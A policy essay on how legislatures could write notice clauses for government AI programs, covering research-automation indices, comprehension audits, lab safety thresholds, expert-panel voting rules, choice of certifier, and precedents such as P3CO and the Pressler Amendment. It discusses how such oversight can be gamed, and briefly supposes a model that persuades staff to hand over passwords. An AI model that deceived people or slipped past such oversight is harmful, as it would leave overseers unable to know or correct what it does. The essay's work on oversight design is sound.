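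Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that such metrics lack a "crisp gate", a level at which somebody has to act. They also note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its own published metrics would trigger limits. They call Chan and colleagues' metrics lagging, including the research tests. That goes too far, since a model may pass such a test months before staff trust it with real work.

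Their alternative is to audit whether people understand the research. An auditor selects a completed piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. If nobody can explain an important part, the developer must pause any release that depends on the work until someone can.

If a share *f* of the work would fail such an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 25 percent, nine audits give at least a 90 percent chance and 17 give at least 99 percent. With *f* at 5 percent, reaching those chances takes 45 and 90 audits. A notice clause could require notifying the legislature of each failed audit without requiring a pause.

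This would give the legislature a trigger for loss of human review, which none of the counts provides. But two auditors grading the same explanation might disagree about whether it was good enough. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one participant described a more general problem: the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the risk people care about.

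### Thresholds that laboratories have written for themselves

Laboratories have tried to set such thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Chan and colleagues quoted it in March 2026, sets a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if its effect, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is like giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

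This would not work in a statute as written. A government program would have no 2024 OpenAI researchers to use as a comparison, and people could disagree about what "highly performant" means. A drafter could instead require a test that gives the model a fixed list of tasks that a research engineer with, for example, eight years' experience can finish in a week. That test would be a dangerous-capability evaluation for research skill, and the clause would have to specify the same eight details as any other such clause.

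Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for "Machine Learning R&D". Chan and colleagues summarise it as covering models that could significantly accelerate AI development, for which the framework recommends high security. The word "could" is useful because the threshold can apply before the acceleration happens. But "significantly" is too vague for an auditor to check. A statute would need to replace it with a number and include a rule for deciding what a model could do.

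Anthropic's threshold comes closest to something a legislature could enact. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year, but the company changed the wording in July 2026. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the new threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

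The number makes this threshold more objective than the other two. The word "expect" lets it apply early, and "plausibly" sets a suitably low standard of proof. The baseline is the weak point, because someone has to decide when AI began to contribute much. METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the proper baseline were 20 percent faster than the one METR used, an estimate of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.6. A statute should therefore state the baseline as a figure in an annex. It should also include the chosen wording in full instead of referring to the company's policy, which the company can change at any time.

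Informed people have disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, even though the threshold is numerical. Anthropic wrote in early November, in the filing for its sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it.

### What the two leading companies have reported

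Anthropic is also the only company here to have published an index of how much of its research AI does. The index first appeared in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates closely with people, and none was at AL5.

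Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If a new version of Claude rated tasks more generously than the last, the share would rise without any change in the work. A statute that used such an index would need people to rate a sample of the same tasks, and the evaluators should keep using one version of the rating model so that they can compare results from month to month.

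The share grew at least 26-fold in six months, but development sped up far less. Anthropic's published estimates show no sustained twofold acceleration. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR's figure on the same kind of index was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, METR explained that its estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

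That difference matters to a drafter because a clause that counted only released or deployed models could miss the whole acceleration. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

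Outsiders can't fully check METR's figure either, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. An agency might give similar reasons for withholding evidence from the public, but those reasons don't justify withholding it from a committee with the right clearance.

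In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

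Both statements can be true, because an intern needs supervision. But the term "intern" would be useless in a statute without a task list, a success rate and a limit on human help. It also does not fit the company's own threshold, because nobody can say how many interns' work equals that of one mid-career engineer. OpenAI also aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A clause triggered by the company's announcement of one would leave the decision about notice to OpenAI.

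### How quickly a share can pass the threshold

Suppose a clause requires notice when AI leads 10 percent of a program's research, and that share grows from 1 to 26 percent in six months, roughly as Anthropic's did. At a constant monthly growth rate, the share multiplies by 26^(1/6), or about 1.72, each month.

| Months since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
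| Share that AI leads | 1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 15% | 26% |

The share passes 10 percent after ln 10 / ln 1.72 ≈ 4.2 months. An agency that measures every quarter finds 5.1 percent at month three and reports nothing. It learns that the share has passed 10 percent at month six, when the share is 26 percent. If staff then take a month to check the figures and clear the notice, the share could be 45 percent by the time the committees read it.

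Monthly measurement would detect the crossing at month five, with the share at 15 percent. A clause based on the rate of growth can trigger notice even earlier. The share rose fivefold in the first quarter, so a rule requiring notice whenever the share is above 2 percent and has more than doubled since the last measurement would have applied at month three, even with quarterly measurement. The result depends on how the share grows. If it had risen by the same number of percentage points each month, it would have passed 10 percent after 2.2 months, and the measurement at month three would have detected the crossing.

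Drafters may be tempted to add a waiting period to a speed-up threshold, so that one unusually good model does not trigger a notice. A clause might apply only when development has run at double speed "for three months". During those three months the program makes six months of ordinary progress, and the duty to notify has not even begun. In general,

ordinary progress before notice = speed-up × (waiting period + time to measure and report)

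Adding a month for analysis and clearance brings the total delay to four months. In that time, a program at double speed makes progress that would normally take eight months, and a program at triple speed makes a year's worth. The waiting period therefore does the most harm in the fastest programs, which are the ones a legislature most needs to know about.

Requiring statistical proof would add more delay. After about a year of faster progress, METR's confidence interval still started at 1.5, well below 2, so a clause requiring 95 percent confidence in a doubling would not have applied to Anthropic even then. It is better to require notice as soon as the best estimate reaches 1.5, and to ask for a second report three months later on whether the acceleration has continued.

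### What changes in a government program

An agency is unlikely to produce an automation index unless a statute requires one. It would also need a consistent way to count tasks. A manager could lower AI's measured share of the work by dividing one human job into ten small tasks, or by recording a week of AI work as a single task. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the American government's database of occupations. A clause could adopt such a list and weight each task by the time it would take a person.

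Percentages are unstable in small programs. If a team of 15 people completes 30 tasks in a month, each task counts for more than 3 percentage points, and two routine jobs could move the share from 7 to 13 percent. Sampling would add to the problem, so a small program should count every task.

Few programs will have a baseline for speed either. Anthropic could compare its progress with a 19-month period before October 2025, but an agency that starts a program in 2027 has no earlier rate of its own. The agency may also be unable to separate the effect of AI research tools from that of buying a better commercial model to fine-tune. If it mostly adapts such models, much of the acceleration will happen at the supplier, and a clause that covers only state programs won't reveal it. The notice could include the supplier's estimate where the agency can get one.

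Contractors may hold most of the evidence, including code, job logs and the instructions that staff give to AI agents. If a contractor uses another company's coding agent, that company may hold some of the records. The agency's contract should require both companies to keep the logs and give an auditor access, because nobody can tell from the finished model how staff and AI agents divided the work last quarter.

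One advantage of small size is that a program making 20 important changes to its training methods each quarter could audit people's understanding of all 20 rather than a sample.

For most government programs, permission is a more practical trigger than a percentage. Someone must decide to let an AI system act without asking, and that decision can leave a dated record:

> The agency head shall notify the committees within seven days after anyone first allows an AI system in a covered program to start a training run of its own design, or to change the code or data for one, unless a named person must first review and approve each action. The agency head shall also notify the committees when AI systems do most of the work on 10 percent of the program's development tasks, counted monthly under Annex C, and each time that share doubles.

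The words "of its own design" exclude ordinary scheduling software, which starts runs that people have planned. The second sentence can produce at most four notices, when the share reaches 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent.

An agency could avoid the permission trigger by having one employee approve hundreds of runs a day without reading them. Chan and colleagues warn that approval may be perfunctory. An auditor can check for this by asking the employee to explain a few randomly chosen approvals. The statute could then treat an approval that nobody can explain as no approval, which would trigger the notice.

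### Research automation against the three tests

Research automation is harder to measure objectively than training compute or performance on a well-specified evaluation. Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether a program gave an AI system permission to start training runs. They may disagree about whether staff or AI did most of the work on a task, and will likely disagree about how much AI sped up the program. The clause should include estimated speed-up as an additional reason to notify, but not as the only one.

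It is also easy to manipulate, because the program and its contractors create almost all of the evidence. They can redefine tasks, choose a favourable baseline or leave out unreleased models, and an auditor without the logs has little to compare their figures with. Permissions are harder to disguise, because the computer system must grant them and a log can record what the AI did next.

Research tests and permissions can give warning before AI takes over much of the work. Measures of AI's share of the work, or of how much it speeds up research, show automation only after it has begun. Each month of delay matters more as the program accelerates, so a committee should treat the first permission as its main warning and expect any percentage it receives to be out of date.

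## Expert judgment as the trigger

Compute thresholds, test annexes and permission rules all require the drafter to foresee what to measure. A clause based on expert judgment can require notice of a danger for which nobody has written a test. Suppose a program's researchers notice that their model can persuade office staff to hand over passwords, but the statute's annexes cover only network attacks and biology. None of the other triggers would require notice, but a chief scientist who had to state in writing whether any model had gained a dangerous new ability would have to report it.

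People who work with a model often know what it can do before a formal test confirms it, and they can keep looking after it gets the top score on a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. Expert-led assessments provided more telling evidence. In these, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

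Relying on expert judgment also has practical problems. Honest experts can disagree about what "dangerous" means. The program usually chooses the experts, and a manager who expects trouble can choose optimists. The experts' pay, promotion and security clearances may also depend on the program, so giving a warning can damage their careers, while staying silent rarely does them immediate harm.

Asking experts for numerical estimates doesn't remove these pressures. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may reward artificially low estimates. For example, an expert who knows that an estimate of 10 percent triggers notice can report 9 percent. Their warning is about estimates of harm, though. Whether a model has a specified capability is a narrower question, and a later test can often show who was right.

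### How sure the experts must be

A judgment clause needs a standard of belief, meaning the degree of confidence that triggers the duty to notify. The table lists wordings from most to least sensitive.

| Wording | Probability that triggers notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | A few percent | Read literally, it covers almost any model |
| "Reasonably anticipates" | No agreed figure | Some readers take it to mean near certainty |
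| "More likely than not" | Just over 50 percent | A 40 percent chance of a dangerous capability goes unreported |
| "Has determined" | No figure; a formal finding must exist | An official can postpone the finding |

The break-even probabilities calculated earlier were 2 percent, and about 17 percent for committees that have grown tired of notices. Both are much closer to "cannot rule out" than to "more likely than not". "More likely than not" would be the right standard only if a needless notice did as much harm as a missed crossing.

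"Has determined" is the weakest wording because the duty arises only if an official chooses to make a determination. For example, the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a committee report with the text of a bill, defines covered AI technologies, including those the government develops, as advanced AI with critical capabilities that "the Director determines" would pose a grave threat if stolen. The definition is for a guide to protecting AI from theft, where this wording does little harm. In a notice clause, a director who never made a determination would not have to send a notice.

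### What the weaker standard gained with Astra

OpenAI used both ends of this scale for the same model within a month. Its safety policy reserves the "Critical" cyber level for a model that can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and write working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments, and was still testing the model. On 1 September, it announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Fortune (2026) described Astra as the first model at that level that the company planned to release.

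The announcements were 25 days apart. If a clause with a seven-day deadline had covered Astra, the committees would have received notice by 14 August under "cannot rule out" and by 8 September under "has determined". OpenAI made several important decisions between the two announcements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. The company also began to monitor every use of Astra with software tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and many of its Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. A legislature notified only under "has determined" would have learned of the capability after that run had resumed.

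This case shows that a developer can act on a possibility, and announce it within a day, without waiting for its tests to finish. It is only one case, and the early suspicion proved correct, so it doesn't show how often a "cannot rule out" finding would be a false alarm.

The phrase "cannot rule out" would still cause trouble in a statute if read literally, because a cautious scientist can rarely rule anything out. A drafter can keep the phrase's sensitivity by stating a probability instead. Ten percent is a reasonable choice because it lies between the two break-even figures and because experts can probably tell 10 percent from 1 percent, though probably not 2 percent from 4 percent.

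### A judgment trigger that the government has tried

American health agencies used a trigger of this kind for research on dangerous viruses. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more harmful or easier to transmit. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing such work, often called P3CO after the White House guidance on "Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight" on which it was based. A separate federal program regulates a list of named pathogens, but a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet, so the framework relied on judgment.

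An agency considering funding a project had to refer it to a departmental review group if the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. An enhanced pathogen was one that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could probably spread widely and cause serious illness or death. The group could review only the projects that an agency referred, and its advice did not bind the agency's funding decision.

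Agencies referred few projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) lists three by September 2022. All three came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and two had begun before the framework existed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) gives a total of four by July 2025. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. The 2014 pause had affected 21 projects, but it used a different definition.

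Critics take the low number of referrals as proof that the trigger failed. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, complains that the group never vetted NIAID-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan. But few laboratories do such work, and NIAID could let applicants remove the part of a project that would need review. If they did, the framework reduced the risk without adding to the count. The count alone therefore cannot show whether the rule deterred dangerous projects or agencies ignored it. A notice clause should require experts to sign and keep their negative answers as well as their positive ones.

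GAO mainly criticized HHS for setting no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could read it as "more likely than not" and others as certainty. Officials at HHS and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes NIAID, called the criteria well defined, yet NIAID had told staff in its own guidance to refer doubtful cases. The order of wordings in the table above is therefore only a rough guide, because an agency that wants to fund the work can interpret a phrase that sounds more sensitive than "more likely than not" as requiring more certainty.

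GAO also could not tell whether the review group had the right expertise. The group's chair chose its members, and HHS did not publish their names or qualifications. Officials explained that staff had received threats over their supposed links to this research. Those threats are a good reason to keep the names from the public, but a committee with security clearance should know whose judgment it is relying on.

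The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory board of outside experts, found a different fault. It concluded that the definitions were too narrow because they concentrated on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*. The board wanted to cover a wider range of research, but its January 2023 draft framework kept the words "reasonably anticipated" (NSABB, 2023). A drafter should decide separately which capabilities to cover and how certain experts must be, since a broad list achieves little if the experts must be nearly certain before they speak. By December 2025, HHS had still not carried out GAO's recommendation to set a standard.

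The government has since replaced the framework. It issued a new policy in 2024 but "quickly rescinded" it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). The current policy, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and, according to the law firm Butler Snow, also replaces P3CO. According to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy defines dangerous research by seven outcomes, such as increasing transmissibility or undermining vaccines.

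Under P3CO, an agency that saw no problem did nothing. Now everyone involved in the research process must attest that a project falls outside the prohibited categories before funding or work can proceed, according to a summary by ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the old reviews (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). For a drafter, this is the most useful change. The policy also provides for an independent review body. It is too early to know whether people will make these attestations more carefully than they made referrals under P3CO.

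### "Novel and significant" spending by the CIA

A similar problem arises under the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, which requires the CIA to notify certain committees of "novel and significant" expenditures. Someone at the agency has to judge which expenditures are both, and in section 501 of its bill the House Intelligence Committee asked the director to issue written guidance on how to do so. The stated purpose was to ensure "timely identification and reporting", which suggests that the committee did not expect the statutory wording alone to produce notices.

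The director's guidance would have to define a novel and significant expenditure, set procedures for checking expenditures against that definition and require prompt notice. The director would brief the committees on the guidance within 60 days of issuing it, and again after any material change. The committees could then object to a narrow definition, but the director would not need their consent.

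The timetable is slow for AI. The director would have 180 days to write the guidance, so the committees might not hear the definition until 240 days after the bill became law. Drafters of an AI clause that refers to "other capabilities of comparable danger" could avoid this delay by including examples in the statute, such as a model that can impersonate officials convincingly enough to obtain classified information. The agency could add examples but would need Congress to remove one.

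### How many experts must agree

When a clause relies on a panel, the voting rule matters as much as the standard of belief. Suppose five experts judge a model independently. Each recognises a real crossing 60 percent of the time and wrongly reports one 10 percent of the time when there has been none. If notice requires two voices, the panel misses a crossing only when none or one of the five recognises it, so the share it catches is

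1 − 0.4⁵ − (5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴) ≈ 1 − 0.010 − 0.077 ≈ 91 percent.

| Voices needed for notice | Real crossings caught | False alarms when there is no crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 68% | 1% |

A majority vote by the panel misses almost a third of real crossings. The best voting rule depends on how likely a crossing is at the time of the vote. Requiring two panelists rather than one to report a crossing lowers the false alarm rate by about 33 percentage points and the detection rate for real crossings by about 8 points. If a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, requiring the second panelist is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is below about 8 percent. Requiring a third is worthwhile only when the chance is below about 0.6 percent. For a panel that votes every quarter on a program making steady progress, two will often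 be the right number.

Frequent votes strengthen the case against letting a single expert trigger notification. Over four quarterly votes in which the capability threshold has not been crossed, a rule requiring only one expert's vote would produce at least one false alarm 88 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a rule requiring two.

Real experts are not independent, because they read the same briefings. Suppose that in 30 percent of real crossings the program's briefing omits the decisive result, so none of the five experts can recognise the crossing. In the other 70 percent, each expert recognises the crossing six times in seven, and so still recognises 60 percent of all crossings. No voting rule could then catch more than 70 percent of crossings. The one-voice and two-voice rules would each catch 70 percent, and the majority rule 68 percent.

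Shared information can also cause false alarms. If a test result misleads all five experts in 5 percent of votes, the false-alarm rate under a majority rule rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent, even though each expert is wrong no more often than before. The majority rule then loses much of its only advantage, a low false-alarm rate.

Pressure shared by all the experts causes more missed crossings when the rule requires more of them to agree. Suppose they all know that the agency's director wants no trouble before a budget hearing, and each one's chance of reporting a real crossing falls from 60 to 40 percent. A rule that requires one expert to report a crossing would still catch 92 percent of them, but a rule that requires two would catch 66 percent, and one that requires three would catch only 32 percent.

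### Writing the judgment down

Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for getting useful estimates from people when data are scarce. Typically, experts answer precise questions separately, read one another's reasons and then answer again, while someone outside the group keeps a record of both rounds. A notice clause can borrow the main steps:

> On the first working day of each quarter, the program's chief scientist, head of security and head of evaluation, and two specialists from outside the agency, shall each state in writing, before any discussion, for each capability in Annex D and any other of comparable danger, the probability that a model in the program has it or will have it within six months. Any of them may submit a new answer at any time. If two of them state a probability of at least 10 percent for the same capability, or one states at least 50 percent, the agency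 head shall notify the committees within seven days and attach every answer with its reasons. A missing answer counts as 50 percent.

Naming the posts stops the agency from choosing a sympathetic panel for each question. It also makes particular people answerable, much as the directors of the American nuclear weapons laboratories must report each year on the stockpile. The agency still decides who fills three of the five posts, so the statute should let someone else pick the two outsiders. The outsiders should be able to read the program's test records and job logs directly, because a briefing written by the program's staff would leave out anything the staff had missed.

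Fixed dates let employees report concerns in a routine quarterly form, so they don't have to volunteer a warning and risk looking disloyal. Experts also need the right to submit the form early. Otherwise, an expert who noticed a new skill on 2 January would have no formal way to report it until April.

The experts should answer again after discussing their reasons, and the agency should apply whichever round comes closer to requiring notice. Discussion can then alert the panel to something most members had missed, but a senior colleague who talks a worried expert down can't prevent a notice that the first round required.

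Committees can also use recorded probabilities to learn whose judgment to trust. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one expert gives a 5 percent chance that a model will pass the intrusion test by the next quarter, another gives 40 percent, and the model passes, their scores are (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90 and (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36. Real crossings are too rare to build a record quickly, but five short-term questions of this kind each quarter would give 20 scored answers per expert in a year. A scientist who always wrote 9 percent to stay below the threshold would soon have a poor score, unless the events she was asked about rarely happened.

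Attaching the answers preserves dissent, which a panel's joint statement tends to obscure. A committee that reads "three experts at 5 percent, one at 15 and one at 60" knows to call the expert who answered 60 to testify. The agency should also send the complete record once a year, including quarters with no notice. Members would then eventually see a lone answer of 40 percent, which would not trigger notice under this clause.

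### Where judgment fits among the triggers

Expert judgment is the least objective of the four triggers. The clause above makes the legal question objective, since any auditor can check whether two answers reached 10 percent, but it does not ensure that the answers are correct.

Expert judgment is also easy to manipulate. A program can influence the result through appointments, briefings and promotions, which leave less clear evidence than a power bill or a test log. Outside experts with direct access to the records reduce the problem. Scoring the experts' judgments also helps, but only after a year or more. A reassuring judgment, like a low test score, should therefore never cancel a notice required by another trigger.

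Expert judgment can be faster than any test, because experts can report a capability they expect within six months or one they noticed this morning. It is also the only one of the four triggers that can cover a danger the drafter never imagined. These advantages justify including it in a clause as an additional reason to notify. But if a panel reports nothing for two years, that alone gives a committee little assurance, because the experts may have seen a danger and learned not to mention it.

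## Deciding who certifies a crossing

A trigger works only if someone measures the capability, someone finds that the measurement meets the level in the statute, and someone sends the notice. Drafts often give all three jobs to "the agency" or its head, which makes it hard to tell later who failed.

### Three jobs

Measurement includes running tests, adding up training operations and collecting experts' answers. The certifier makes the finding by comparing the measurement with the statute and settling doubtful points, such as whether an unusual solution to a task was cheating. Sending the notice means writing to the committees through a secure channel before the deadline.

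Suppose one program director holds all three jobs. Her staff run the network-intrusion test, and the model succeeds in two of ten runs, which is enough to require notice. She thinks one of the successes was a fluke, orders a repeat and gets one success in ten. She records no crossing, and the committees hear nothing. She may be sincere, but nobody outside her office knows about the first test, so nobody else can check her decision. If evaluators from another office had run the tests and sent each result straight to a certifier, the certifier would have a record of the two successes.

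Dividing the jobs among several offices adds places where a notice can stop. Suppose each of three offices does its job properly in 80 percent of real crossings, independently of the others. The committees then receive notice in only 0.8³ ≈ 51 percent of cases, whereas a single office with the same record would notify them in 80 percent. A drafter who divides the jobs must therefore limit each office's power to stop the process. Results should go to the certifier automatically, the finding should have a deadline, and someone else should be able to send the notice if the agency head does not.

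The skill a certifier needs depends on the trigger. An auditor who can read a log can decide whether a model succeeded twice in ten runs, but it takes a specialist to decide whether AI has made a program's research 1.5 times as fast.

### The candidates

The ratings below are rough and assume no change in existing powers.

| Candidate | Access to the program | Technical skill | Independence | Speed |
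|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program head | Complete | High | None | Hours |
| Agency head | Complete, but through subordinates | Depends on staff | Little | Days |
| President | Complete, but through subordinates | Depends on staff | Little | Days to months |
| NSA Director | Complete at the NSA; needs cooperation elsewhere | High for cyber, less certain for biology | None for the NSA's own programs, better for others | Days, once a testing team is in place |
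| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Only what the agency grants | High for testing models | Moderate; outside the program but under the same President | Days to weeks |
| Inspector general | Broad, though some agency heads can block an audit | Good with records; would need to hire testers | Fairly good, though the President can dismiss most of them | Weeks |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Limited for intelligence work | Good with records | Strong | Months |
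| Cleared outside panel | Only what the agency grants | High if well chosen | Depends on who picks and pays the members | Weeks |
| Legislature's technical staff | Only what the agency hands over | Usually thin | Strong | Weeks, once the facts arrive |

The program head has to supply the measurements but should not certify them alone. The agency head is a natural choice to send the notice, since he can speak for the agency and a committee can call him to testify.

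Executive Order 14409 already gives one of these officials, the NSA Director, a related power. The Federal Register text assigns the Director "such a determination" in its passage on the threshold for a covered frontier model. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding that a particular model has met it, or both. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but doesn't need their agreement. The order sets no deadline for a decision on any one model and creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

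If Congress attached a notice duty to this power, the Director would be a reasonable certifier for an Energy Department model that can attack networks. But for a model the NSA itself uses, such as the versions of Mythos it is reportedly trying out, the same official would control the threshold, the test and the finding. The statute should therefore name a different certifier for the NSA's own programs.

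CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and has mainly tested commercial models under voluntary agreements. The order lists the Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among the officials to be consulted on the voluntary framework and the benchmark process, but it does not require the NSA Director to consult either official on the threshold. It also gives CAISI no right of access to classified programs. A statute could provide that right, along with clearances and secure computers, and CAISI could then do the measurement for agencies that lack their own testing team.

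Inspectors general are internal watchdogs who report both to their agency's head and to Congress. They have broad legal access to records, but the secretary of war can stop a Pentagon inspector general's audit that would touch on intelligence or sensitive operational plans. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, so Congress gets a kind of notice even when an audit is blocked. Their independence is also limited. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

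No agency head can dismiss the GAO's staff. The GAO can sue for an agency's records, but not for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars Congress from giving executive power to the head of the GAO, because Congress can remove him. A GAO finding that legally obliged an agency to act might conflict with that ruling, while a GAO report to a committee would not.

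The same concern applies to the legislature's own staff, and Congress has had no comparable technical office since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Cleared staff could still usefully compare notices with the raw test results. A parliament under a different constitution may be able to let its own auditor certify.

An inspector general is probably the best of these certifiers for triggers that depend on counting, provided that evaluators from outside the program do the measuring. Two American precedents show how much depends on who signs and on the consequences of signing.

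### The Pressler Amendment

Pakistan was secretly trying to build a nuclear weapon in the 1980s while serving as the main route for American aid to the guerrillas fighting Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted to end aid to Pakistan unless the President certified that it neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, the White House and its supporters won a weaker version that covered only possession.

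President Reagan signed the Pressler Amendment on 8 August 1985. It barred aid and military sales to Pakistan in any fiscal year unless the President certified in writing, to the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the proposed aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would possess one.

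In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a source's claim that Pakistan had produced a weapon in early October. The agency had similar reports but was still trying to confirm them. In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent the White House *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), which reported that Pakistan had made enough highly enriched uranium for one or more devices. Pakistan's leader, General Zia, had promised not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent, and Adelman wrote that Zia had lied about breaking the promise.

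Adelman also reminded the White House that the government's definition of possession included having all the parts needed to assemble a device quickly. He saw no basis for his agency to make a convincing certification. The next month, a State Department briefing book estimated that Pakistan's enrichment plant could produce enough material for several devices a year, but still gave the department's assessment as "Pakistan does not possess a device".

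Reagan certified Pakistan again that October. A week later, the newspaper report *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence, which people in the administration considered reliable, that Pakistan had recently made dramatic progress towards a weapon.

Officials disagreed more sharply in 1987. In July, customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national who was trying to buy a special steel for enrichment equipment. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) reports that in November Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying, while Adelman asked the President to wait to keep pressure on Pakistan. Reagan certified on 17 December, the same day a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts.

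Reagan (1987), Reagan (1988) and Bush (1989) are certifications with the same title, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*. Each certifies both points in a single sentence, with identical wording, and none gives evidence or mentions the disagreement. American officials later said in interviews that the administration issued the 1989 certification knowing that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the limits earlier presidents had set for it.

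In October 1990, President Bush did not issue the certification, and aid to Pakistan stopped. The aid had been worth $581 million in the fiscal year that had just ended, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Pakistan had also ordered 28 F-16 fighters, which Pressler (1995) told the Senate were still undelivered nearly five years later.

The timing only loosely fits the theory that two presidents lied until the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, because Soviet forces withdrew in February 1989 and Bush still certified Pakistan that October. New intelligence may also have mattered in 1990. The wording of the law also made the earlier certifications easier to defend. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* reports that State Department lawyers counted a disassembled device as possession, but not a set of parts with an essential element missing. A country could therefore hold plenty of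 enriched uranium and still be certified. The Los Angeles Times' *'83 Memo Warned of Pakistan Nuclear Effort* (1992) described the aid as an apparent violation of the law, citing a 1983 memo about an active weapons project. Glenn's version of the law would have covered such a project, but the Pressler Amendment did not.

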